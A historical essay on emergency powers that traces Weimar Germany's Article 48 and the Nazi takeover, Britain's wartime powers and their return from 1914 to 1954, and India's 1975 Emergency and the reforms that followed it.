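The last government with a parliamentary majority, a coalition under the Social Democrat Hermann Müller, broke up in March 1930 over how to pay for unemployment insurance. Hindenburg, a monarchist field marshal who had been president since 1925, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. Brüning's cabinet had no majority. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, he said at the outset that he would use Article 48 if the Reichstag did not support his policies.

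He did so within four months. According to the historian Peter Borowsky's *Zerstörung oder Zusammenbruch?* ("Destruction or Collapse?", 2005), on 16 July the Reichstag rejected part of Brüning's plan to balance the budget, by 256 votes to 193. The cabinet put the whole plan into force by decree, although most constitutional lawyers held that a government could not enact by decree a bill the Reichstag had rejected. No earlier government had tried. On 18 July the Reichstag revoked the decree by 236 votes to 221. Brüning immediately announced that the Reichstag was dissolved, and on 26 July, when no parliament was sitting to revoke it, Hindenburg signed a new version of the decree.

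The Nazis held 12 seats in the Reichstag that Hindenburg dissolved, which could have sat until 1932. In the September election they won 107.

Brüning stayed in office because the Social Democrats tolerated him. They did not support his measures, but they helped defeat motions to repeal them. According to Borowsky, they did so because they feared another election and because they governed Prussia, Germany's largest state, in coalition with Brüning's party. The first repeal vote came in December 1930, on a package of cuts that also contained some concessions to workers. The online chronology *December 1930* attributes the Social Democrats' vote to the risk that repeal would lead to dissolution. The motions failed by 292 to 254, and later ones, in October 1931, failed by as many as a hundred votes.

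Borowsky takes his yearly totals from the historian Eberhard Kolb:

| Year | Ordinary laws | Emergency decrees | Reichstag sittings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 67 (after the coalition broke up in March) |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

The Reichstag's index roughly confirms the decree figures. It lists three decrees for the second half of 1930, and adding the two that the Reichstag revoked in July gives Kolb's total of five. It lists 42 for 1931, two fewer than Kolb, and 36 for 1932 up to 4 September, which makes the figure of 66 for that full year plausible.

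The totals count every decree equally, regardless of its importance. Some decrees dealt with a real emergency, such as the bank closures of July 1931. Others covered a fee for foreign travel, spring fertiliser, the tax on spirits and the screening of foreign films. In March 1932 Hindenburg authorised three months of national revenue and spending by decree. The Reichstag was also losing control of public money, a power the Roman Senate had kept over its dictators.

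Decrees could also outlast their original purpose. Brüning introduced a tax on people who left the country, to discourage them from taking their capital abroad. The bpb history notes that the Nazis later used the tax to rob Jewish emigrants.

### The men around Hindenburg

As lawmaking passed from the Reichstag to the executive, fewer people controlled the executive. Hindenburg, who turned eighty-five in 1932, made the most important decisions, which were who would be chancellor and whether the chancellor could use Article 48. He listened to very few people, mainly General Kurt von Schleicher, who ran the defence ministry's political office; Otto Meissner, who headed the president's office; and his own son Oskar. Franz von Papen, a conservative aristocrat, joined them in 1932.

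Hindenburg's advisers had started planning for a new government before Müller's coalition failed. In December 1929, according to Borowsky, Schleicher and Meissner told Brüning that the president would not keep Müller in office once the Reichstag had approved a new agreement on Germany's war reparations. By January, people around Hindenburg were describing the future cabinet as "anti-parliamentary" and "anti-Marxist". Hindenburg refused to let Müller use Article 48 but then let Brüning use it, so access to the emergency power depended more on who was chancellor than on the state of the country.

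Brüning lost office in the same way he had gained it, through Schleicher's influence with Hindenburg. Hindenburg won re-election in April 1932 with 53 percent of the vote, but he resented owing his victory to Social Democrats and Catholics. He also disliked Brüning's plan to settle farmers on bankrupt estates and his ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force. On 8 May Schleicher privately agreed with Hitler to get Brüning dismissed, the ban lifted and the Reichstag dissolved, in return for Nazi toleration of the next government. Brüning was out of office by the end of the month. Schleicher picked Papen to replace him, and reportedly saw him as a figurehead.

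Papen had almost no support in parliament. On 12 September the Reichstag voted 512 to 42 for a motion that combined no confidence in him with the repeal of his latest economic decree. Hindenburg had already signed an order dissolving the Reichstag, citing the danger that it would demand the decree's repeal. Article 48 gave the Reichstag the right to make that demand.

After another election, Papen wanted to suppress all parties and rewrite the constitution, with the army's help if necessary. Schleicher opposed this and became chancellor in December. Papen then began talks with Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne and won over Meissner and Oskar von Hindenburg, whose role Borowsky describes as "not provided for in the constitution". Industrial and farming lobbies also pressed the president. Schleicher resigned when Hindenburg refused his request to dissolve the Reichstag. On 30 January 1933,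 Hitler became chancellor of a cabinet with three Nazis and nine conservatives.

Borowsky concludes that a small group of men brought Hitler to power, and that he never won it through an election. He adds that they would have had no interest in Hitler without his millions of votes. Their choice of chancellor therefore depended on popular support that they could not control.

### The takeover of Prussia

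Seven weeks after becoming chancellor, Papen used Article 48 against Prussia, which contained about three-fifths of Germany's people. Prussia's coalition government had lost its majority in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker because the new state parliament could not agree on a replacement. On 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, near Hamburg, led to gunfire and many deaths. Papen used the violence as a pretext, and on 20 July a presidential decree made him commissioner for Prussia, with power to remove its ministers. He put another commissioner in charge of the interior ministry and its police.

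The Social Democrats did not resist by force. The army was ready to act against them, and with six million people out of work, a general strike had little chance. The historians Karl Dietrich Bracher and Erich Matthias thought they should have resisted anyway, because even complete failure could not have done more damage than inaction did. According to Borowsky, later research supports the party's caution, since the Nazis had already infiltrated the Prussian police.

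Prussia went to court instead. Carl Schmitt appeared for the national government, and Hermann Heller represented the Social Democrats in the Prussian parliament. Schmitt argued that the president was the guardian of the constitution and had to judge for himself whether order was in danger. The Prussian side answered that Papen had caused much of the disorder by lifting the ban on the SA in June, and that he had done so to please Hitler. This accusation looks well founded, because Schleicher's agreement of 8 May included lifting the ban.

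On 25 October, the court ruled partly for each side. It found that Prussia had not neglected its duties, so the president could not punish it on that ground. But it allowed him to transfer the Prussian ministers' powers temporarily to a commissioner to restore order. The ministers kept their titles and their right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, while the commissioners kept control of the police. The judges had asserted their power to review a president's emergency decrees, but their ruling came three months after the decree and restored very little of the ministers' power.

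The conservatives who took over the Prussian police soon lost control of them when Hitler became chancellor and his colleague Hermann Göring took charge of Prussia's interior ministry. Within a month, Göring had enrolled tens of thousands of SA men and other paramilitaries as auxiliary police.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree

The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February 1933, six days before an election. Police arrested a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene, and historians still argue whether he acted alone. The government blamed a Communist conspiracy. The next day Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State, which suspended all seven rights that Article 48 allowed a president to suspend.

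Earlier decrees had also suspended rights, but the Reichstag Fire Decree applied to the whole country "until further notice" and gave the main new powers to Hitler's cabinet. Ebert had given emergency powers to officials he could dismiss, first a minister and then a general. Police could now hold people indefinitely without charge, and prisoners had no effective way to challenge their detention in court. The decree also let the cabinet take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order. In March 1933 the Nazis used this provision to replace the state governments they did not yet control.

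The Reichstag could not revoke the decree at first, because Hindenburg had dissolved it on 1 February at Hitler's request. The police arrested thousands of Communists during the election campaign. On 5 March the Nazis won 44 percent of the vote and, with their conservative allies, a narrow majority that did not want to revoke the decree. Formally, the decree was what Schmitt would have called a commissarial measure, a temporary one meant to protect the existing order, but Hitler used it to destroy that order.

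### The Enabling Act and its renewals

Hitler still needed Hindenburg's signature on every decree. The Enabling Act of March 1933 ended this dependence by letting the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag or the president. The chancellor signed these laws himself, and they could depart from the constitution.

The act needed a two-thirds majority. When the Reichstag voted on 23 March, armed SA men stood in the hall, and the police had arrested or driven away all 81 Communist deputies and about two dozen Social Democrats. The 94 Social Democrats who attended voted no, and 444 deputies voted yes. If all the absent Communists and Social Democrats had voted no, the act would still have passed with about 69 percent of the vote, so the Centre Party's votes were decisive. Its deputies acted under threat and after Hitler had promised to respect the churches and the courts, so it is hard to say how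 freely they voted.

On paper the act had several limits:

- It would expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced Hitler's.
- Laws made under it could not affect the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as institutions.
- The president's powers were to remain untouched.

None of the Enabling Act's safeguards worked. The act was supposed to lapse if the government was replaced, but when Alfred Hugenberg, the most powerful conservative minister, resigned in June 1933, Hitler treated the government as unchanged. He abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934 and took over the president's powers when Hindenburg died that August. The Reichstag voted to renew the act in 1937 and 1939, as the sunset clause required, but the Nazis had been the only legal party since July 1933, so both votes were a formality. In 1943 Hitler extended the act by decree, with no end date.

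Even the cabinet did not keep the power the act gave it. It met less and less often, and its last meeting was in February 1938.

### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

Karl Dietrich Erdmann argued that parliamentary government destroyed itself in March 1930, when the parties on the two wings of Müller's coalition lost the will to compromise. On this view, Article 48 filled a gap the parties had left. Werner Conze even saw Brüning's cabinet as the last attempt to save democracy. Kolb and Bracher hold that people on the right set out to use Article 48 to disable the Reichstag. Borowsky sides with them, partly because Brüning wrote in his memoirs that he had meant to restore the monarchy. The memoirs were published in 1970, so they are weak evidence of what he intended in 1930. The conversations of December 1929 are much better evidence, because they took place before the coalition failed.

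The comparison with 1923 partly supports Erdmann. Article 48 had the same wording then, but the president wanted the republic to survive, and two-thirds of the Reichstag would still vote for an enabling act. After July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so they could block any government but would never form one together. A better emergency clause could not have given that Reichstag a democratic majority.

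The lack of a majority explains less about the two years before that. Brüning's opponents repeatedly lost votes to repeal his decrees, so most deputies were willing to let him govern, though not to vote for his measures. Decrees let the Social Democrats tolerate cuts to wages and pensions without approving them, and let Brüning avoid bargaining for their votes. Without Article 48, the two sides would have had to reach an agreement or face the voters. They might well have failed to agree, but in July 1930 they would have been negotiating in a Reichstag with only 12 Nazi deputies.

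The economic historian Knut Borchardt argued in 1979 that Brüning had no real alternative to his cuts, and scholars debated the claim for two decades without reaching agreement. If Borchardt was right, a government with a parliamentary majority might have imposed similar hardship and lost voters to the Nazis anyway.

Article 48 alone probably did not destroy the republic. On 18 July 1930 the Reichstag revoked a decree, as the article allowed, and Hindenburg overcame the revocation by using his separate power to dissolve parliament. That power and his free choice of chancellor let a few men who disliked parliamentary government do without it while it might still have recovered. West Germany's 1949 constitution gave the president no general power to rule by decree and very little freedom to dissolve parliament, and it allowed parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a new one.

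## Britain's wartime powers and their return, 1914–1954

In May 1940 the British Parliament gave ministers power over every person and all property in the country, a power at least as sweeping as any a German president had claimed under Article 48. Voters removed the wartime prime minister five years later, and by the end of 1954 later governments had given up most of that power. Britain is the best evidence that a democracy can concentrate power on this scale and get it back, although the return took nine years after the war and was never complete.

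### The statutes of 1914, 1939 and 1940

Parliament passed the Defence of the Realm Act with almost no debate on 8 August 1914, four days after Britain entered the First World War. The Act let the government make regulations for public safety and defence by Order in Council, a decree that ministers draft and the monarch formally approves. The first version was short and dealt mainly with spies and saboteurs, letting courts-martial try them even if they were civilians. Parliament then widened the Act several times, and ministers used it to censor newspapers, take over factories and close pubs in the afternoon.

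The emergency law for the next war was more carefully drafted. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates, the government told the Commons on 24 August 1939 that its new bill had to pass both Houses that day, and both passed it. The *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* let ministers detain people, seize property, search any premises and suspend or amend almost any existing law, but it ruled out military conscription, industrial conscription and courts-martial for civilians. Charges that the Treasury imposed under the Act lapsed after 28 days unless the Commons approved them, and the Act would expire after a year unless Parliament extended it.

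The ban on industrial conscription lasted nine months. On 22 May 1940, two days after German tanks reached the English Channel, Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and a minister in Winston Churchill's new coalition, asked the Commons for power to make people place "themselves, their services, and their property" at the government's disposal. Hansard (1940) records that he began at 3.36 p.m., and the Lords had the bill before six. According to the Australian Hansard (1940), a minister who brought a similar bill to the Australian Senate a month later said the British one had taken under three hours in total to pass both Houses.

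Attlee said that the Minister of Labour would be able to direct anybody to do any job, and to set the pay and hours. Banks would operate under government orders, and the excess profits tax would be 100 percent. David Kirkwood, a Labour member whom the government had deported from Glasgow during the previous war, asked several times whether the government would now conscript wealth as well as workers. Attlee answered that it was taking power over all persons and property, but would not use all of that power at once. From the end of 1943, the Ministry of Labour sent about one in ten of the young men it called up, chosen by ballot, to the coal mines instead of the forces.

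Most members accepted the bill because they expected to control its use later. Ministers had to lay each regulation before Parliament, and either House could annul it. H. B. Lees-Smith, who spoke for Labour members outside the government, thought the House could safely grant such powers because it could question ministers about them on any day it sat. James Maxton, a socialist who had forced a vote on the previous emergency bill, did not want to lead a "ludicrously small" opposition and promised to examine the regulations instead.

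In August 1940 the government also asked to loosen the ban on military trials so that it could set up special courts in areas under invasion. The minister insisted that these would be civil courts, meant to avoid having military ones (Hansard, 1940). No invasion came, and the courts never sat.

### The war cabinets

The statutes transferred power from Parliament to ministers but let the prime minister decide how many ministers would direct the war, and both wartime leaders chose very few. Until December 1916, a cabinet of more than twenty ran the war, arguing at length and keeping no minutes. David Lloyd George replaced it with a War Cabinet of five: himself, the Conservatives Andrew Bonar Law, Lord Curzon and Lord Milner, and Labour's Arthur Henderson. Only Bonar Law ran a major department, so the others could spend their time on the war. Jan Smuts, a South African minister who sat in neither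 House of the British Parliament, joined them in 1917.

Neville Chamberlain's War Cabinet of 1939 had nine members. Churchill cut it to five in May 1940: himself, Chamberlain, Lord Halifax, Attlee and Arthur Greenwood. He later let it grow to about eight. He also made himself Minister of Defence and dealt directly with the heads of the armed forces, whose ministers were outside the War Cabinet, so fewer people controlled strategy than the list of members suggests. Churchill also kept the atomic bomb project secret from most of the War Cabinet, including Attlee, his deputy.

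Hamilton had warned that small groups could conspire and then blame one another. The British war cabinets avoided the worst of this for two reasons. Lloyd George created a secretariat that recorded decisions and told departments what to do, so his war cabinet left a much better record than the larger cabinet it replaced. Both war cabinets also included members of rival parties. In late May 1940, Halifax wanted to find out what peace terms Italy might help arrange. Churchill opposed this and needed the support of the two Labour members, who could have brought down the coalition by leaving. He won their support before he took his case to the other ministers.

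The power to give orders was spreading to more people, even as fewer people controlled strategy. Attlee told the Commons that each minister would be the competent authority in his own field, and Sir Herbert Williams, a Conservative, pointed out that in practice this meant the minister's officials. Williams complained that four days earlier somebody had requisitioned 160 buses for the army, which had used them so badly that 100 were already under repair. Citizens were much more likely to suffer from this kind of mistake than from a War Cabinet decision, and Parliament's power to annul regulations did little to prevent it.

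### What Parliament could still do

The Commons had brought down a prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, two weeks before it passed the 1940 Act. After a failed campaign in Norway, he won a vote on 8 May by 281 to 200, but his usual majority was more than 200, and about forty of his own supporters voted against him. Labour then refused to serve under him, and he resigned on 10 May. So when members gave Churchill enormous powers on 22 May, they knew they could remove him too.

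The House of Commons never came close to removing Churchill during the war. He won a confidence vote in January 1942 by 464 to 1, and after the fall of Tobruk that summer he defeated a motion of censure by 475 to 25, but he had to defend himself in the House each time. In March 1944 the government lost a vote on equal pay for women teachers by one vote, and Churchill made members reverse it by treating the question as one of confidence. A popular wartime leader could therefore use a confidence vote to discipline Parliament.

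Parliament's scrutiny had other weak points. All the main parties had joined the coalition, so there was no official opposition. Hansard (1940) records Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer, telling the Lords that he was not speaking for "an Opposition which does not exist". There was also no general election between 1935 and 1945, but the government could not postpone one by regulation. Parliament had to pass a new Act every year to prolong its own life, and the unelected House of Lords could veto these bills, although it could only delay most others. By-elections continued, and independent candidates won several.

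### Detention under Regulation 18B

Ministers used their most dangerous power, detention without trial, under Regulation 18B. In the First World War, the government never held more than about seventy people at once under the equivalent rule. According to the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson's 1987 lecture *Rhetoric, Reality, and Regulation 18B*, a committee of officials decided in 1937 that the next war would need a broader power, one that covered people who merely opposed the war as well as people with ties to the enemy.

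The first version, issued on 1 September 1939, let the Home Secretary detain anyone if he was "satisfied" that it was necessary. MPs revolted, and in November the government replaced it with one that required him to have "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations, or had recently taken part in acts that endangered the country. Detainees could take their case to an advisory committee, but without a lawyer, and the Home Secretary could ignore the committee's advice.

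Only 26 orders had been made by then, and the security service, MI5, had submitted a list of just 23 names before the war. The fall of France changed the scale completely. The government added a rule aimed at members of suspect organisations and detained hundreds of members or former members of Sir Oswald Mosley's fascist party. Simpson gives these figures for the number of people in custody:

| Date | Detainees under 18B |
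|---|---|
| End of August 1940 (the peak) | 1,428 |
| End of 1942 | 486 |
| End of 1943 | 266 |
| End of 1944 | 65 |
| End of the war in Europe, May 1945 | 11 |

The government issued 1,847 detention orders. Some of the people held were probably dangerous, but others plainly were not. The police had Harry Sabini, a London racetrack gangster, detained on the grounds that he was of "Italian origin" and that enemy agents might choose him to lead an uprising. He spent nine months in custody, although he was born in London, had an English mother, had never visited Italy and spoke no Italian.

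The courts gave detainees almost no help. Simpson found only one whom a judge ordered released, Captain Charles Budd, and the police arrested him again ten days later under a new order. The government used an older power, the royal prerogative, to intern around 30,000 citizens of enemy countries, many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis, and no court could review those internments. The government changed the policy after protests in Parliament and the press. The protests had grown when a German submarine sank a ship carrying internees to Canada and hundreds of people drowned.

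### *Liversidge v Anderson*

Robert Liversidge was a Royal Air Force intelligence officer. He was born Jacob Perlsweig, the son of a Russian rabbi in London, but said his parents were Canadian when he applied for his commission. Simpson thinks he lied because he feared the air force would reject a man with foreign Jewish parents. In May 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered his detention as a person of hostile associations. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked the court to make the government disclose its grounds.

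In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to interpret the requirement of "reasonable cause" that the Commons had won in 1939. The Lords decided by four to one that a judge could not ask the Home Secretary what his cause was, although the wording seemed to allow it. The majority held that he needed only to believe in good faith that he had reasonable cause. This gave the new wording nearly the same effect as the old.

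Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that "if a man has a broken ankle" cannot mean "if he thinks he has a broken ankle". He compared his colleagues' reading with Humpty Dumpty's claim in Lewis Carroll that words meant whatever he chose. In a famous passage, reproduced in David Allen Green's *In this country amid the clash of arms the laws are not* (2021), Atkin accused judges of being "more executive minded than the executive". Viscount Maugham, who had presided, was offended enough to write to a newspaper, and then had to explain his letter to the other peers (Hansard 1941).

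The majority made a serious practical argument that the evidence against a detainee might come from secret agents, and that a judge could not assess evidence he could not see. The Home Secretary also answered to Parliament, which received monthly figures on detention. But Parliament could not examine 1,800 individual cases, and a rule that bars judges from asking for any reasons protects careless decisions as well as decisions based on secret evidence. Atkin was also right about the language, because Parliament had chosen it after rejecting the wording that the majority effectively restored.

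The Spectator (1941) observed that same week that Parliament could still rewrite the regulation if it preferred Atkin's version, but Parliament did not do so. Judges adopted his view only long after the war. In 1963 Lord Reid called the decision "very peculiar", and in 1979 Lord Diplock said the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". By then the law had returned to its peacetime standard, 38 years too late to help Liversidge, and nobody can be sure that judges would uphold it in another invasion scare.

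The number of detainees in Britain fell by two-thirds between August 1940 and the end of 1942, although the government was winning nearly all its cases. Ministers released people as the danger of invasion faded and the advisory committee worked through the files. They did so mainly because they no longer thought detention was worth the trouble of defending.

### Giving the powers back

Labour left the coalition soon after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the country voted on 5 July. Labour won 393 seats, a large majority. Churchill was immensely popular as a war leader, but he resigned on 26 July, the day of the results, while Japan was still fighting.

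Attlee's new government quickly gave up powers over political liberty but kept most powers over the economy. Britain was short of food, fuel and dollars, and Labour believed in planning. The Supplies and Services (Transitional Powers) Act of 1945 extended the economic regulations for five years, and another Act in 1947 let ministers use them for wider purposes, such as raising exports. Churchill called the 1947 measure a blank cheque for totalitarian government. From 1947 to 1950 the Minister of Labour could again direct people into jobs, though he hardly ever did. Ministers also delegated powers to others. The Spectator (1948) described how one had given local councils his right to requisition houses.

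The controls came off over nine years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 1945 | The government revokes Regulation 18B |
| February 1946 | The Emergency Powers (Defence) Acts expire, but economic controls continue under the 1945 Act |
| July 1946 | Bread rationing begins, which Britain had avoided throughout the war |
| July 1948 | Bread rationing ends |
| March 1949 | Clothes rationing ends |
| May 1950 | Petrol rationing ends |
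| August 1951 | The government revokes a 1940 order that had banned most strikes |
| February 1952 | People no longer have to carry identity cards |
| September 1953 | Sugar rationing ends |
| July 1954 | Meat rationing, the last control on food, ends |

Household coal stayed on the ration until 1958. Voters had chosen a party that openly favoured controls, and Parliament renewed those controls, so not all of this was emergency power that ministers refused to surrender. But ministers still used the wartime method of making rules by order that would otherwise have needed an Act, and it was easier to keep an existing power than to ask for a new one.

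### Identity cards and *Willcock v Muckle*

Identity cards show how this happened. Parliament introduced them in September 1939 to help mobilise the country against Germany. After the war, ministers defended them as a way to catch deserters, and then as an aid to rationing, the health service and the Post Office Savings Bank. The police routinely demanded them. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1951), the Marquess of Reading reported that London's police had begun using them to build an index of motorists' past offences. He also read out a letter from a friend who could not get a ration book because he had lost his card, but who got a new card at once from an office in the next street without any proof of who he was.

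In December 1950 a policeman stopped Harry Willcock, a Liberal who managed a dry-cleaning firm, for speeding in north London and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused, and he argued in court that the emergency that justified the law was over (Mark Egan, *Harry Willcock*, 2014). The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment, and seven senior judges dismissed his appeal in June 1951.

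His difficulty was the wording of the expiry clause. The registration law of the First World War was to last for "the continuance of the present war and no longer", so it expired automatically when the war officially ended on 31 August 1921. The 1939 law would end only when the government issued an Order in Council declaring that the emergency was over. The government had issued such an order in 1950 for another Act with an identical clause, but not for this one. Reading complained that ministers had apparently ended the emergency for the powers they no longer wanted while continuing it for those they did.

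Lord Shepherd, replying for the government, pointed to the Soviet threat, the Atlantic treaty and conscription. He said the register behind the identity cards had helped the army find about 10,000 reluctant conscripts and would take a year to rebuild. These were reasonable arguments for a national register, and the government could have used them to support a new bill. Instead, it used a law passed to deal with one danger to deal with another, without asking Parliament whether it agreed.

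Willcock lost, but his case had some effect. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the use of wartime laws in peacetime, and London's police commissioner told his officers to demand identity cards only when absolutely necessary, according to Hansard (1951). The Lords passed Reading's motion. A Conservative government took office in October and abolished the cards the following February, but Egan notes that it had not promised to do so and presented the decision as a way to save money.

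### What stayed behind

Some wartime rules became permanent under other names. Parliament let most of the Defence of the Realm regulations lapse, but it had already passed the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which let the government declare an emergency when strikes or other action threatened supplies of food, water, fuel or transport. This was the first such power for peacetime, and Parliament limited it. A proclamation lasted one month, regulations lapsed after seven days unless both Houses approved them, and the government could not use the power to ban strikes or conscript workers. Governments proclaimed emergencies under the Act about a dozen times before Parliament replaced it in 2004.

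Other survivals attracted less attention:

- The Aliens Restriction Act of 1914, which Parliament extended into peacetime in 1919, remained the basis of immigration control until 1973.
- The afternoon closing of pubs, a measure to keep munitions workers sober, lasted in England and Wales until 1988.
- An Act of 1964 made permanent a wartime regulation that let the government put soldiers to work on urgent civilian tasks.

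Taxes and public spending also settled well above their pre-war levels after both wars, a pattern the economist Robert Higgs calls the ratchet effect. Powers over individuals that people would not tolerate in peacetime were easier to abolish than taxes or licensing rules they had grown used to.

### Why the return happened

Both wars had a visible end, which clearly helped bring detention to an end. Once Germany had surrendered, a Home Secretary could hardly claim that a British fascist might help it invade. But the end of the fighting did not determine when the law would change. The First World War legally ended almost three years after the fighting stopped, and after the Second, Britain did not formally end its state of war with Germany until July 1951. Powers that depended on there being an enemy ended quickly, but those that could serve another purpose, such as rationing or identity cards,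 lasted until politicians chose to drop them.

The survival of party competition probably mattered more. The parties suspended most electoral contests during the war but kept their members, money and ambitions, so a rival government was ready in 1945 and again in 1951, when the Conservatives won partly by promising fewer controls. A new government could give up powers it disliked without admitting a mistake, because its opponents had held them.

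Wartime leaders could also be removed from office. Chamberlain fell after a revolt in the Commons, and Churchill was voted out in a general election. In Weimar Germany, the president could protect a chancellor by dissolving parliament. A British prime minister could ask for an election, but he could not govern for long in wartime without the confidence of the Commons. The MPs who had given him his powers could therefore remove him as well as withdraw those powers, even while Parliament was approving nearly everything he asked for.

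These explanations are hard to test because Britain won both wars, and nobody knows what its politicians would have done after a defeat or during a war without end. Northern Ireland offers a partial comparison within the same state. Its own parliament passed a Special Powers Act in 1922, which allowed detention without trial and was supposed to last one year. The Ulster Unionists, who won every election there for fifty years, renewed the Act repeatedly and made it permanent in 1933. It stayed in force until 1973, a year after London took over the government of the province. Recurrent political violence gave the Unionists a reason to keep the Act that ministers in London did not have, but the Unionists also never had to fear that their opponents would use it against them.

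## Emergencies declared by a few people: India in 1975 and South Korea in 2024

In wartime Britain, Parliament voted to give ministers great power, and a few of them then directed the war. Indira Gandhi in India in 1975 and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea in 2024 instead each decided on an emergency with a handful of trusted people, then used it to take power from everyone else. Neither country was fighting a war. India's Emergency lasted twenty-one months, and South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours.

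### The night of 25 June 1975

On 12 June 1975 a judge in Allahabad convicted Prime Minister Indira Gandhi of electoral malpractice and cancelled her election to Parliament. The offences were fairly minor. A government official had worked on her campaign, and state employees had put up platforms for her rallies. But the conviction barred her from elected office for six years. While she appealed, the Supreme Court let her attend Parliament but not vote there (The Indian Express, 2024). Jayaprakash Narayan, a veteran of the independence movement who was leading mass protests against her, asked the police not to follow immoral orders.

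Article 352 of the constitution let the president proclaim an emergency if "internal disturbance" threatened India's security. An Indian president acts on the government's advice, so in practice the decision was Gandhi's. On 25 June she took Siddhartha Shankar Ray, a lawyer and the chief minister of West Bengal, to explain the idea to President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed. Her son Sanjay and a few aides also knew, but most of the cabinet did not.

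Ahmed signed the proclamation around midnight, according to *When the Cabinet approved Emergency*, an excerpt from the lawyer J. P. Goyal's memoir. Police arrested Narayan and other opposition leaders before dawn, and the authorities cut off electricity to the Delhi street where most newspapers had their offices. The cabinet met at six in the morning and approved the proclamation, which was already in force.

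India's rules of government business already required a prime minister to take such a proclamation to the cabinet. Gandhi used Rule 12, which allowed her to depart from the rules in urgent cases, and told Ahmed she could not hold a meeting that night. The next government appointed a commission under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate, and it published *Shah Commission of Inquiry* (1978). The journalist Inder Jit writes that the commission's evidence left no doubt that Gandhi could easily have called the ministers together. The ministers assembled the next morning at about ninety minutes' notice.

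The Shah Commission concluded that the Emergency was Gandhi's decision alone and was wholly unjustified, according to South First's *Fifty years of Emergency*. Her opponents had appointed the commission, and she refused to testify. Its terms of reference covered only the Emergency and the days just before it, as Outlook India's *The Emergency* notes, so it had little basis for judging the months of unrest that she gave as her reason for the declaration. Its account of how she bypassed the cabinet is more reliable because it draws on official papers and the testimony of the people she bypassed.

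### Detention, censorship and *ADM Jabalpur*

The commission found that the government held nearly 35,000 people under its main preventive detention law and arrested about 75,000 more under wartime defence rules. That was far more than Britain had detained under Regulation 18B, even allowing for India's much larger population. The government amended the detention law so that it no longer had to tell detainees why it was holding them. Censors read newspapers before publication and restricted reports of what was said in Parliament and the courts.

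Parliament could have stopped the Emergency, because a proclamation lapsed after two months unless both houses approved it. But Gandhi's Congress party held about two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, and some opposition members were in prison. Parliament approved the Emergency in July and then amended the constitution so that no court could review it. In 1976 Parliament twice postponed the general election by a year.

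Nine of India's regional high courts held that detainees could still ask a judge whether their detention was lawful. The government appealed, relying on a presidential order that suspended people's right to go to court to protect their life and liberty. During the hearing, Justice H. R. Khanna asked the attorney general whether there would be any remedy if a policeman killed a man out of personal enmity. The attorney general replied that there would be none while the Emergency lasted.

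In April 1976 the Supreme Court nevertheless decided for the government by four votes to one in *ADM Jabalpur*. The ruling went further than the British decision in *Liversidge v Anderson*, where the majority had required the minister to act in good faith. In India, a detainee could not challenge his detention even if an official had ordered it out of malice. Khanna, the one dissenter, resigned the following January after the government passed over him and made a junior colleague chief justice. The Supreme Court overruled the decision in 2017.

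### Sanjay Gandhi and the end of the Emergency

Sanjay Gandhi, who was twenty-eight when the Emergency began, held no government office and no seat in Parliament. He gave instructions to ministers, chief ministers and officials from his mother's house, and they mostly obeyed, because they assumed he spoke for her and could end their careers. South First describes his position as "extra-constitutional authority".

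He concentrated on clearing slums and reducing the birth rate. According to the commission, the authorities demolished about 150,000 structures in Delhi during the Emergency. State governments set sterilisation quotas, and some of them withheld salaries or licences from people who refused the operation. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in the year to March 1977, roughly three times as many as the year before.

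Sanjay's role is an extreme case of narrowing. Parliament could question a minister or vote him out, but it could do neither to Sanjay, who held no post. An order he gave by telephone might leave no record, so the official who carried it out could not later prove he had received it. Churchill's War Cabinet was also small, but it was more formal because it was made up of ministers and kept minutes.

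In January 1977 Gandhi called an election for March and released most of the opposition's leaders. Historians still disagree about why. She may have believed reports that she would win, or wanted voters to approve what she had done. Congress fell from 352 seats to 154, and both Gandhi and Sanjay lost their own seats. The Janata Party, newly formed by several opposition parties, took power. Chawla, a judge in a later case about the Emergency, records that it ended on 21 March.

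India returned to democracy through an election, just as Britain had changed governments through one in 1945, but Gandhi chose when to hold India's. Parliament would very likely have agreed to another postponement if she had asked for one.

### The 44th Amendment

The Janata government tried to make another such Emergency harder to impose. In 1978 the Parliament of India passed *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment) Act*, whose official statement of purpose referred to "correcting the distortions" that earlier amendments had introduced during the Emergency. Shanti Bhushan, the law minister who signed the statement, had represented Gandhi's opponent in the Allahabad case.

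| Question | In 1975 | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an emergency? | War, external aggression or "internal disturbance" | War, external aggression or "armed rebellion" |
| Who decides? | The cabinet, under rules that the prime minister could set aside | The cabinet, which must send its decision to the president in writing |
| When must Parliament approve it? | Within two months, by a simple majority in each house | Within one month, by two-thirds of those voting and more than half of all members in each house |
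| How long can it last? | Indefinitely after one approval | Six months, after which both houses must approve it again by the same majorities |
| Who can end it early? | The president, on the government's advice | The Lok Sabha too, by a simple majority; a tenth of its members can force a special sitting within 14 days |
| What happens to free speech and assembly? | Constitutional protection lapses in any emergency | It lapses only in war or external aggression |
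| Can the president stop courts from enforcing the right to life and liberty? | Yes | No, and he cannot suspend certain protections against unfair prosecution either |
| Can courts review the proclamation? | No, after Parliament barred review in August 1975 | Parliament removed the bar |

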